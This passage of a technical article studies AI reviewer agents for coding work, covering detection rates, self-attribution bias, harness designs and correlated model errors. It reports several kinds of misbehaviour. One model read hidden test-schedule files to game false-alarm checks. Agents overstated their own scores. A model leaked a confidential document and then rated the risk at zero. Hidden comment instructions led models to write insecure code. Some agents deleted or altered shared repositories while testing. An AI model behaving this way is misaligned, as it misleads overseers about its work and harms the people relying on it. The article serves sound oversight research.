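The four Claude models, Kimi K3 and the two GLM models accepted nearly everything, including 77–95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models rejected much more, including 41–58% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra detected about 60% of the errors, similar to the reviewer in the worked example, but it also flagged almost as large a share of the correct code. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, had d = 23% and f = 8%, close to the lenient reviewer described above. It rejected the wrong code and accepted the correct code in 19% of pairs, compared with 4–13% for the others. These figures are averages over all ten authors, and a reviewer's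 strictness also depended on whether the code was its own.

The reviewers couldn't see the hidden tests that decided which code was wrong, and the version history no longer showed who had written it. Many wrong implementations in these chains do what the latest request asks but break something that an earlier request had asked for. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make three Python decorators (markers that attach extra behaviour to a function) work together. It looked for earlier requirements about how each decorator should behave alone, and concluded that there were none because the decorators had only been added in the previous commit. But the previous request had specified this behaviour, and the agent's own earlier code had provided it. A reviewer that doesn't know about the earlier request has little reason to object to the new code.

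Some of the implementations counted as wrong may have been correct. A language model rechecked the doubtful cases among all 4,787 failures in the chains and attributed 795, about one in six of all the failures, to tests that were stricter than the written request or contradicted it. A careful reviewer would accept such code and appear to have missed an error. This could lower the highest achievable detection rate to around 83%, but it can't explain why some reviewers detected only 5% or 10% of errors. The prompt may explain some of the split between lenient and strict reviewers. Cuadron and Gupta don't print it, and a different wording could well have changed how readily each model rejected code.

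Opus 5 found 71.9% of the known bugs in CRBugBench but rejected at most 11% of the wrong implementations here, partly because the two studies asked for different things. A list of six findings can include the real bug in fourth place, but a verdict requires the reviewer to be sure enough to reject the work. The errors also differ. CRBugBench contains bugs that people eventually noticed, while most of the changes in the chains had already been through the author agent's own tests, which remove the errors that are easiest to expose. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular reviewer, prompt and kind of error, so a team can't take d from one study and f from the other.

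### What author agents repair and break

The formula also requires s and b, which Cuadron and Gupta measured with their bare message that verification had failed. Five models repaired between 29% and 45% of the errors after one such message in the conversation where they had written the code. Naming the failing tests raised the rate from 30% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about as much for Kimi K3. Repeating the bare message took about three rounds to achieve the same. This is a reason for reviewers to attach a failing test to each finding.

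To measure b, they sent the same message at random after correct submissions. In the continuing conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol broke its correct work in 1.4% of these false alarms and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%. When the harness started each repair in a fresh conversation, the rates were 3.5–11.4%. An agent without its earlier reasoning has to work out again why the code is as it is, which probably makes it easier to mislead. All these rates are far below the 25% in the worked example, but the message contained no specific claim. A reviewer that convincingly describes a nonexistent fault and suggests a fix could cause more damage.

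Even a small b adds up over a long project. On 100 chains of 20 requests, GPT-6 Astra completed 49% without any check and 64% with a check that caught every failure and raised no false alarms. When the check also raised false alarms on half of the correct submissions, the model completed 53%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44%, 60% and 47% under the same three conditions. With false alarms on half of its correct submissions, an agent faces about ten in a full chain. If each has a 1.5% chance of breaking something, at least one will do so in about 14% of chains. The false alarms also used about a third of all model calls. False alarms on one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points.

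GPT-6 Astra introduced a new failure in 6.2% of the requests that it began from sound code. As a rough estimate, if an equally strict reviewer checks that work and the author agent makes repairs in the original conversation, with s = 45% and b = 1.7%, accuracy rises by about 0.7 points. If the agent makes them in a fresh conversation, accuracy falls by about 0.9 points, because s is 36% even when the agent knows which tests failed, and b is 4%. These rates come from separate experiments, so the exact figures mean little, but the comparison suggests that the reviewer should start in a fresh context while the author agent keeps its old one for repairs.

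### Anthropic's figures for its own reviewer

Companies that sell reviewing agents publish different numbers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), an announcement from March, describes a service that sends several agents to look for bugs in each pull request. The agents then check the suspected bugs to remove false positives and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15–25. Anthropic uses the service on nearly all of its own pull requests and reports these results:

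- The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.
- Of the pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5.
- Of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, 31% received findings, with an average of 0.5.
- Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

The last figure covers only the findings that the reviewer reported for engineers to mark. It leaves out missed bugs, so it doesn't measure how reliable the reviewer is. Suppose the reviewer reports 100 bugs and 99 of them are real. The share of incorrect findings is 1% whether the code contained 110 bugs, of which the reviewer found 90%, or 990, of which it found 10%.

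The step that removes false positives can improve this figure while making the reviewer worse at finding bugs. If the checking agents are unsure about a real bug and drop it, the reviewer misses that bug, but the remaining findings look more accurate. Anthropic doesn't report how many real bugs this step removes.

The figure is a share of findings, not of correct changes, so it isn't a false-alarm rate either. It suggests that false alarms are rare, but only if engineers mark the mistaken findings, and a busy engineer may ignore them instead. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's 52.7%, which is the share of comments that led authors to change their code.

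The other figures don't show the detection rate because nobody knows how many of the pull requests contained bugs. Larger changes receive more findings, while in CRBugBench detection was lower on larger changes. Both can be true if large changes contain many more bugs and the reviewer finds a smaller share of them. Anthropic also describes a one-line change that would have broken the login system of one of its services. The reviewer marked the change as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem. This example shows that the reviewer can catch serious bugs, but not how often it does.

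### Measuring a reviewer with planted faults

A team can measure its reviewer's misses if it puts the errors there itself. It could proceed like this:

1. Collect about 50 finished changes that the team has good reason to believe are correct.
2. Copy each one and plant one fault in the copy. For each fault, write a test that passes on the original and fails on the copy.
3. Give the reviewer all 100 versions in random order, each in a fresh context and with the same instructions and access as in ordinary work.
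4. Count a planted fault as detected only if a finding describes that fault. The share detected is the estimate of d.
5. Have a person check the findings on the 50 unchanged versions. The share of these versions with a mistaken finding serious enough to cause a revision is the estimate of f.
6. Pass the findings to the author agent, let it revise the work, and run the tests again. This gives s and b.

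In the cache project, a planted fault could remove the tenant's identifier from the key in one of the places where the program builds the key. The fifth step occasionally turns up a real bug in a version everyone thought was correct, and the team should then exclude that version from the count. The sixth step needs good tests for the unchanged versions too, because otherwise the team won't notice when a revision breaks one.

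With 50 versions of each kind, the results are still imprecise. If the reviewer detects 30 of the 50 faults, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 72%. If it raises false alarms on 10 of the 50 correct versions, the true false-alarm rate could be between 11% and 33%. With the values for s and b from the worked example, the break-even point could be between about 5% and 20% of outputs wrong. Planting 200 faults would narrow the range for the detection rate to between 53% and 67%. A small trial can show that a reviewer misses nearly everything, but it can't show whether review helps when the share of wrong outputs is close to the break-even point.

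Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones. A reversed comparison, for example, is visible in the changed lines, and reviewers found such bugs most easily in CRBugBench. More than half of the open-source bugs there required knowledge from outside the changed lines. A fair test set should therefore include faults that only show up together with another file, faults in large changes, and missing pieces as well as wrong ones. A team can also build a private benchmark from its own past bugs, as Yang and colleagues recommend. In their method, the team finds the change that introduced an old bug, restores the project to that moment and deletes everything later, including the fix. These bugs are realistic, but the benchmark leaves out any that nobody found.

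The reviewer must not be able to read the answers. Cuadron and Gupta first ran their false-alarm experiment with the schedule of alarms in a folder that the agent could open. GPT-5.6 Sol read at least one of these files in 13–19% of attempts. It resubmitted its work unchanged after 11.3% of the false alarms in that run, but after only 1.4% once they moved the files out of reach. The list of planted faults and the tests that expose them therefore belong outside the reviewer's container, and the project's history shouldn't show which lines have just changed.

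A team can also use the detection rate to estimate how many errors remain in new work. If a reviewer that finds 60% of planted faults reports 12 real ones in the same code, the code probably had about 20, and the reviewer missed about 8. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. They are probably harder to find, so the true number is likely to be higher. To decide whether review and revision are worthwhile, the team also needs p, the share of the author agent's outputs that are wrong. It can estimate p by having people thoroughly test a random sample of outputs, including ones the reviewer accepted. The team has to repeat these measurements whenever either agent's model changes.

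## Separate review compared with self-checking

Having an agent review its own work takes the least compute, because it has already read the project and the task. It can say in a few sentences whether a cache fix, for example, is correct, while a new session has to read everything again. But agents tend to rate their own work too highly.

*AgentTime* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex overestimated the scores of their finished programs by an average of 20 percentage points on ProgramBench, a benchmark with hidden tests. Their estimates had little relation to their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several programs that scored below 50%. On a task involving the PHP source code, Sol and Claude Opus 5 both noticed that the work had gone badly but still estimated their scores at around 70%, when the true scores were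 7% and 14.5%.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes the same tendency in three agents that solved between 22% and 35% of their tasks. In its opening example, the estimated chance of success is 72% before the agent writes any code. A second agent raises the estimate to 78% while the first is working, so using a separate agent doesn't by itself prevent overconfidence.

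### Self-attribution bias

A model might overrate its code simply because it can't tell good code from bad. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found another cause. A model often judges a piece of work more favourably in the conversation where it produced that work than it judges the same work in a new session. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in three arrangements:

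- **Same response:** the model writes a patch (a set of code changes) and rates it in one answer.
- **Follow-up question:** the model writes the patch, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** the patch appears in the user's message at the start of a new session.

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The models rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the projects' own tests determined whether it was.

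Khullar and colleagues measured the quality of the ratings by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests higher than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and rating every passing patch above every failing one scores 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the rating was requested in a follow-up question, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one response. This means it rated an incorrect patch above a correct one in about 1 pair in 100 in a new session, compared with 8 to 11 pairs in 100 in the session where it wrote the patch. Rating in the same session inflated the scores of incorrect patches, where a check matters most, more than those of correct ones.

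Telling a model who wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context and told them that they had written the patches, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. For any one model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They shifted much more when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer. Telling the reviewer that another model wrote the code is therefore a poor substitute for starting a new session. A new session also seems to work even if the reviewer is told that it wrote the code itself.

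The bias also affected decisions about safety. Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure code, then asked whether a project should accept the result. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it judged its own work in the original conversation. In a simulation of company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it answered did not consistently help.

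On the coding tasks, the bias mostly disappeared when a model rated code that another model had written, even if the prompt presented the code as the rating model's own earlier answer. In that setup, Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99. Planted faults would therefore fairly measure a reviewer in a fresh session, but they would probably overstate how well an agent checks its own work, because the agent did not write the faults.

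Khullar and colleagues tested short exchanges in which a model wrote a patch in one step. A coding agent works for much longer and can run tests, whose results don't depend on how the agent rates its own work. The experiments also measured ratings and approvals, not whether checking improved the final code.

### The self-correction blind spot

A related weakness appears while a model is still answering. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The model corrected a user who asked for 1 + 1 and claimed the answer was 3, but when its own answer began with that claim, it stopped there without correcting it. The model knew the right answer in both cases, so ignorance can't explain why it left its own error uncorrected.

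Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% in 14 openly available models whose developers had not trained them to work through a problem at length before answering. The errors occurred in work ranging from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

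Adding "Wait" after the error and having the model continue from there reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, almost the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Common collections of example answers almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake, so models rarely learn to do it. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

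The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, in a design where the model usually had the knowledge to correct them, so it doesn't mean that a fresh session would reveal two thirds of an agent's missed errors. When Tsui put errors that models had really made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch. The rest may include many errors that the models could not recognise in any setting, and a new session with the same model would not help with those.

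Reasoning models, which most current coding agents run on, showed little or no blind spot. This seems to conflict with the finding that more reasoning did not remove self-attribution bias. The results may differ because Tsui tested whether a model corrects an answer it is still writing, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge finished work. A reasoning model may be good at correcting errors as it writes and still judge its finished work too generously.

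### The same model in a new session

If self-attribution bias were the main obstacle, the same model should find many more errors in a fresh session. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed the work either in the session that had produced it or in a new one.

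Song scored the reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of findings that match a planted error). A low value of either lowers the score.

| Review by the same model | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
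| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was 1.5 points ahead of a single self-check, a difference that chance could easily produce. It did not detect more errors, but it raised fewer findings that matched no planted error. It was clearly ahead of a second review in the original session, where asking "Are you sure?" again added mostly noise.

These data are weak. The first version of the paper claimed a larger benefit, but that result came from one of three runs. Song also later excluded a set of self-checks because 92% of the descriptions in them appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. With those records included, the fresh session would have significantly outperformed every alternative. Song couldn't fully verify the remaining records either. Song matched findings to errors automatically, by location and keywords, so some correct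 findings may have counted as false alarms.

### Seventeen ways to organise checking

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking leads to better finished work, which none of the experiments above did. It used 17 designs, sorted into four layers by when the check happens.

The simplest layer is initial instructions that tell the author agent to run its work and look at the real output. Reminders repeat this during the work. Agents seem to need them, because without a reminder they followed only 6.2–13.6% of their editing steps with a recognisable check before making another edit or ending the run. A completion gate is a message that the harness sends when the author agent tries to finish. It may request another look at the changes or a test run, or report that an automated check found the task incomplete. In the last layer, a separate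 reviewer examines the work and sends findings back.

Seven models served as author agents: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.7 Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus. It costs less per token (a word or part of a word) than five of the author models, about as much as MiniMax-M2.5 and more than DeepSeek V4-Flash.

The reviewer started in a fresh context with the task, the author agent's changes and a shell in the sandbox that held the work. It had instructions to list the requirements by importance, test each one by running the work, and accept only what a test had demonstrated. It could write temporary tests but was not allowed to change the work. If it objected, the author agent received the findings and had one chance to revise. The harness then accepted the result without another review.

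Zhang and colleagues used tasks from two coding benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, such as setting up a web server, and SWE-bench Verified is a screened subset of SWE-bench. Without an added check, the author agents solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the average gains in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the cost without a check. The cost includes the reviewer's work and the revisions.

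| Layer | Designs | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | 3 | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | 8 | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | 1.48–1.56 for rejections |
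| Separate review | 4 | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

Separate review was the only layer in which every design gained at least 3.9 points on both benchmarks. Instructions and reminders brought smaller gains but added almost no overhead, so a team can use them with or without a reviewer. Reminders also reduced how much text the author agents wrote. Instructions worked better in the system prompt than at the end of the user's request.

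The completion gates are the closest comparison because they also send the author agent back to work at the end. Just asking the agent to inspect its changes added 0.7 and 0.5 points on the two benchmarks. The most successful gate added 6.0 and 6.2 points. It sent the agent the message "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete" either when the agent tried to finish or once 80% of the time had passed.

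No such verification had taken place. The harness rejected right and wrong work alike, so the gain formula reduces to p·s − (1 − p)·b. The gate could still improve the results because the author agents fixed more wrong pieces of work than they broke correct ones. This is consistent with the low rates at which Cuadron and Gupta's agents broke correct code after a false alarm in the original conversation.

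Results from a gate that rejects everything suggest that some of the gain from separate review may come simply from sending the author agent back to work, whatever the findings. The findings do seem to matter on Terminal-Bench, where the best review gained 9.5 points and the best gate 6.0. On SWE-bench Verified, the best review gained 6.6 points and the best gate 6.2, but one author model, Kimi K2.7 Code, accounts for the difference. It gained 17.2 points from that review and 3.4 from the gate. Without Kimi, the best review averages 4.8 points and the best gate 6.7. The main advantage of separate review on this benchmark is therefore its lower cost. A reviewer that approves correct work lets the author agent stop, while the gate makes it keep working, and the gate's rejections added about 50% to the cost.

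However, a cost ratio of 1.00 is partly luck. The author agent works the same way with or without a review until the review begins, and the review can only add to the cost, so the agents must have happened to spend less before the review than they did in the runs without a check. Similar chance variation affects the accuracies.

### What the reviewers found

On one Terminal-Bench task, the author agent, MiniMax-M2.5, had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines that also contain an IP address. It wrote a pattern, tested it and declared it done. The reviewer then tried the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern missed the date. The pattern worked only when the date came after the address, but the task did not require that order. After receiving this example, the author agent repaired the pattern in several attempts and passed the benchmark's tests. In a run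 without a reviewer, the same model wrote 39 test cases, and its pattern passed all of them but failed the benchmark's tests.

The reviewer succeeded here because it tried an input that the author agent had not considered but could have found. In another run of the same task, MiniMax-M2.5 faced the gate that rejects everything, looked for a problem, tried a date in front of the address, and repaired the pattern without help.

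Another task was to rewrite a COBOL program in Python. Qwen3.7-Max produced a version that passed the model's own comparisons with the original. The reviewer tested a payment that made a balance negative. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL record has no room for, so the record became one character too long. The author agent reproduced the fault and corrected it.

A correct finding may also come too late to be acted on. On a task about cancelling parallel jobs, the reviewer of GLM-5.2's work confirmed that jobs were not cleaning up properly after a cancellation. The run reached its 45-minute limit before the author agent fixed the problem.

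Self-checks can damage the work when the author agent runs them on the original instead of a copy. In one task, the author agent had to set up a server that publishes files from a shared repository. After a completion gate, Kimi K2.7 Code tested the server by adding lines to the published files, left them there, and failed. On the same task, Qwen3.7-Max followed its initial instruction to test its work and deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also deleted a script that the server needed, and the rebuilt version failed. A reviewer could make the same kind of mistake, but the original would be unharmed if the reviewer worked in a disposable copy.

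### What the reviewer sees

The four review designs differ in whether the reviewer sees only the author agent's changes or also the whole execution record, and in whether it bases its checks on the task alone or also on the author agent's claims. A reviewer that starts from the claims has to treat each as a hypothesis and try to disprove it. For example, if the author agent wrote that it had tested two tenants, the reviewer would run that test. The instructions describe the author's changes or session as a map that "tells you WHERE to look, never what is TRUE." A reviewer that sees only the changes still finds some claims in the code comments.

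Zhang and colleagues built a third benchmark, VisualBench, with 18 visual tasks such as games and interactive charts. Human raters compared each checked result with an unchecked one, and didn't know which was which. The net preference is the share of comparisons that the checked version won minus the share it lost. The reviewers on VisualBench always started from the author's claims.

| Reviewer sees | Checks start from | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | VisualBench, net preference |
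|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Claims and task | +5.9 | +5.1 | +21.2 |
| Changes | Task | +6.9 | +6.6 | not tested |
| Execution record and changes | Claims and task | +8.4 | +6.1 | +13.2 |
| Execution record and changes | Task | +9.5 | +3.9 | not tested |

No design was best on every benchmark. Using the execution record was associated with larger gains on Terminal-Bench and a smaller one on VisualBench. On SWE-bench Verified, it helped reviewers that started from the claims and hurt those that started from the task. The Terminal-Bench result is probably because many of its tasks leave behind installed programs, running servers and changed settings, which a list of changed files doesn't fully show. SWE-bench repairs consist almost entirely of changed files.

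Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The smallest Terminal-Bench gain is not quite comparable with the others, because Zhang and colleagues measured it against a baseline of 56.8%, not 55.1%. The four designs' final accuracy ranged from 62.0% to 64.6%, and among the reviewers that started from claims, the execution record added only 0.8 points.

The VisualBench averages depend heavily on Qwen3.8-Max, whose net preference was between 71 and 92 points with a reviewer and never above 4.3 with any other kind of check. Without this model, the average falls to about 11 points for reviewers that saw the changes and about 4 for those that also saw the execution record. A reviewer that only reads a game's code may miss that nothing moves on the screen. Requiring reviewers to open the result and look at it raised these averages to about 13 and 10, respectively.

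Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer only the task and the changes by default, partly because including the execution record raised the reviewer's own cost by 29–43% on the coding benchmarks. This default seems sensible for ordinary code changes such as the cache fix, and it fits the earlier reasons for withholding the author agent's diagnosis. However, the Terminal-Bench results suggest that a reviewer firmly told to distrust the record may benefit from seeing it.

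Some faults are also visible only in the record. *SWE-Critix* (2026) distinguishes between verifiers that judge only the final result and those that also look for undesirable behaviour along the way. If an author agent copied customer data into a temporary file while testing the cache and later deleted the file, the changes would look clean. A team that worries about this could have one reviewer judge the result from the changes and another read the record for misconduct.

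### More rounds and more reviewers

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of reviews on Terminal-Bench, using the reviewer design with the smallest gain there. These reviewers saw the changes and started from the claims.

| Reviewers | Rounds | Accuracy | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| 1 | Up to 2 | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| 1 | Up to 4 | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| 2 | 1 | 64.4% | $0.60 |
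| 4 | 1 | 65.8% | $0.62 |

A second round added 2.9 points, and allowing two more added only 0.5. In each later round, the reviewer received its earlier checklist but first had to derive the requirements from the task again. It then repeated the tests that had failed and checked whether the revision had broken anything important. With Qwen3.7-Max as the author model, a second round raised accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2%, but with Kimi K2.7 Code it lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.3%.

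When there were several reviewers, each worked in its own context without seeing the others' findings, and a single objection sent the work back. Four reviewers came close to the accuracy of four rounds of review and cost 19% less. The reviews cost about 14 cents per attempt either way, so the saving came from the author agent, which received all the findings together and revised its work once.

When four reviewers check the work in a single round, nobody checks the revision that follows. Two rounds with one reviewer were practically as accurate and cost a cent less, and the second round covers the revised work. Two rounds therefore look like the better choice for a change where a regression would do serious damage, such as the cache fix.

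### How far the comparison can be trusted

The study is small. Zhang and colleagues describe using 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and starting with 30 from SWE-bench Verified. For most models, the published percentages are consistent with 28 Terminal-Bench tasks and 29 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each attempted three times. The best gain on Terminal-Bench is therefore about 55 more successes in roughly 580 attempts, and the best gain on SWE-bench Verified is about 40 in 609, 15 of them from Kimi K2.7 Code. The tables give no margins of error. The attempts also aren't independent, because all seven models worked on the same tasks, and a reviewer that is good at two or three of those tasks can raise every model's score.

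The researchers also chose the tasks partly by how well agents had done without a check. For Terminal-Bench, they ran four of the seven author models on all 89 tasks and aimed for a balance of tasks that the models usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. For SWE-bench Verified, they adjusted the set after a first run to include some tasks with room for improvement and others that agents reliably solved. This selection makes improvements and regressions easier to see, but the size of the gain applies only to this mix of tasks, not to ordinary work.

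How tasks are selected can also exaggerate gains. An agent that fails a task through bad luck will tend to do better the next time, with or without a review. If Zhang and colleagues used the same runs to choose the tasks and to set the baseline, every design would look somewhat better than it is. This effect can't be large, because four of the self-checking designs scored slightly below the baseline on SWE-bench Verified. It would also apply to all the designs, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the size of any one gain.

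In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A correct approval can therefore count as a missed error, as in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, and a repair may pass because the author agent remembers the published solution. Both make the differences between designs harder to interpret, especially with only 29 tasks.

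The gains may also not hold for stronger author agents. The agents in the study left 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 29% of the SWE-bench tasks unsolved. Under the gain formula, the same reviewer would help less, or even do harm, when fewer outputs are wrong.

The study's most important limit is that it doesn't show how much of the gains came from the fresh session and how much from using a model that makes different mistakes. The reviewer differed from the author agent in both session and model, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the author agent's own model as the reviewer in a fresh session. Song (2026) points out in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that a new model also brings a different level of ability, so even an experiment that changed only the model would not isolate the effect of independence.

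The instructions also differed. The self-checking agents received a few sentences, while the reviewer received a long procedure with a weighted checklist, a list of common oversights and a rule against trusting its first impression. An author agent with the same procedure might have found more of its own errors. A team that wants similar gains should therefore copy the whole arrangement, including the instructions, because asking the author's model the usual question in a new session may not produce them.

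## Reviewers from the same model, a different model, or several at once

A fresh session keeps the author agent's reasoning out of the reviewer's context. But if both agents run on the same model, they still share what that model learned in training, including its misconceptions. The common advice is therefore to use another company's model as the reviewer, or several reviewers. How much this helps depends on how often the agents miss the same faults.

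### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing, and the pair still misses 40%. Most real pairs fall somewhere between, and the correlation ρ measures where. To calculate it, write down a 1 for each fault that a reviewer misses and a 0 for each one it finds, and correlate the two lists. If each reviewer misses a share m, both miss

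m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

With ρ = 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.12 = 28% of the faults. The second reviewer then reduces the share of missed faults by 12 percentage points, compared with 24 when ρ = 0. In general, correlation multiplies this reduction by 1 − ρ.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. If chance alone decides who misses what within each group, 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones get past both reviewers. That is 25% of all faults, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38.

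The same formula applies to an author agent and its reviewer. Suppose each gets 30% of tasks wrong, and the reviewer judges the work by solving the task again. If their errors are independent, the reviewer gets the right answer on 70% of the tasks the author got wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 35%.

For larger groups, a formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of reviewers:

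k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the actual number of reviewers. With ρ = 0.5, two reviewers are worth 1.33 independent ones, four are worth 1.6, and no number of them is worth more than 2. The formula describes how much information an average or a vote contains. It is only a rough guide when a single objection sends the work back, because the share of faults that all the reviewers miss depends on more than the correlations between pairs of reviewers.

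Extra reviewers also add false alarms. If two reviewers each flag 20% of correct outputs, 36% of correct outputs get at least one flag when the false alarms are independent, and 28% when their correlation is 0.5. A second reviewer therefore raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in the gain formula. The worst pair would miss the same faults but raise different false alarms.

### Separately written programs that fail together

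In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Software engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently. If three versions each fail independently in one case in a thousand, at least two fail together in only about three cases in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished, and the researchers then ran all 27 on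 a million more inputs.

The programs were individually very reliable, with six never failing and 23 of the 27 giving the right answer on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed. The students also gave similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

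Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification. They had 23 models, each in one of five harnesses, write the program in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

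Most of these joint failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check, among other things, whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A reviewer that makes this mistake would approve any of those programs.

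Using different harnesses reduced the overlap in failures only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same harness and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different harnesses.

Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The drop is less impressive than it looks, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average is about 173. Two correct programs can outvote a faulty one, but voting fails when two of the three share the circle mistake.

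### How strongly language models' errors correlate

Recent measurements show that models' errors correlate strongly and different models share fewer errors than copies of one model do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares numerical estimates, such as rough guesses of large quantities. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compares 17 models that answer questions about images. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge the quality of other models' answers.

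| Task | Models compared | Error correlation | Two are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates | One model, answering twice | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Numerical estimates | Different models | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Questions about images | Same family | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Questions about images | Different families | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| Judging answers | One base model, trained twice | 0.36–0.39 | about 1.45 |
| Judging answers | Different models | 0.24 | 1.61 |

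Error correlations vary with the task and how errors are measured, so only comparisons within a task are very informative. In each task, the less closely related pair of models had the lower correlation, but even two different models were much less useful than two models with independent errors would be.

The effect of models coming from the same family is less consistent. A family is a developer's series of related models, such as Qwen or Llama. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family did not share a clearly larger part of their errors than models from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the effect of family varied by dataset. Bugaud found a clear difference, but several of his same-family pairs were variants of a single model.

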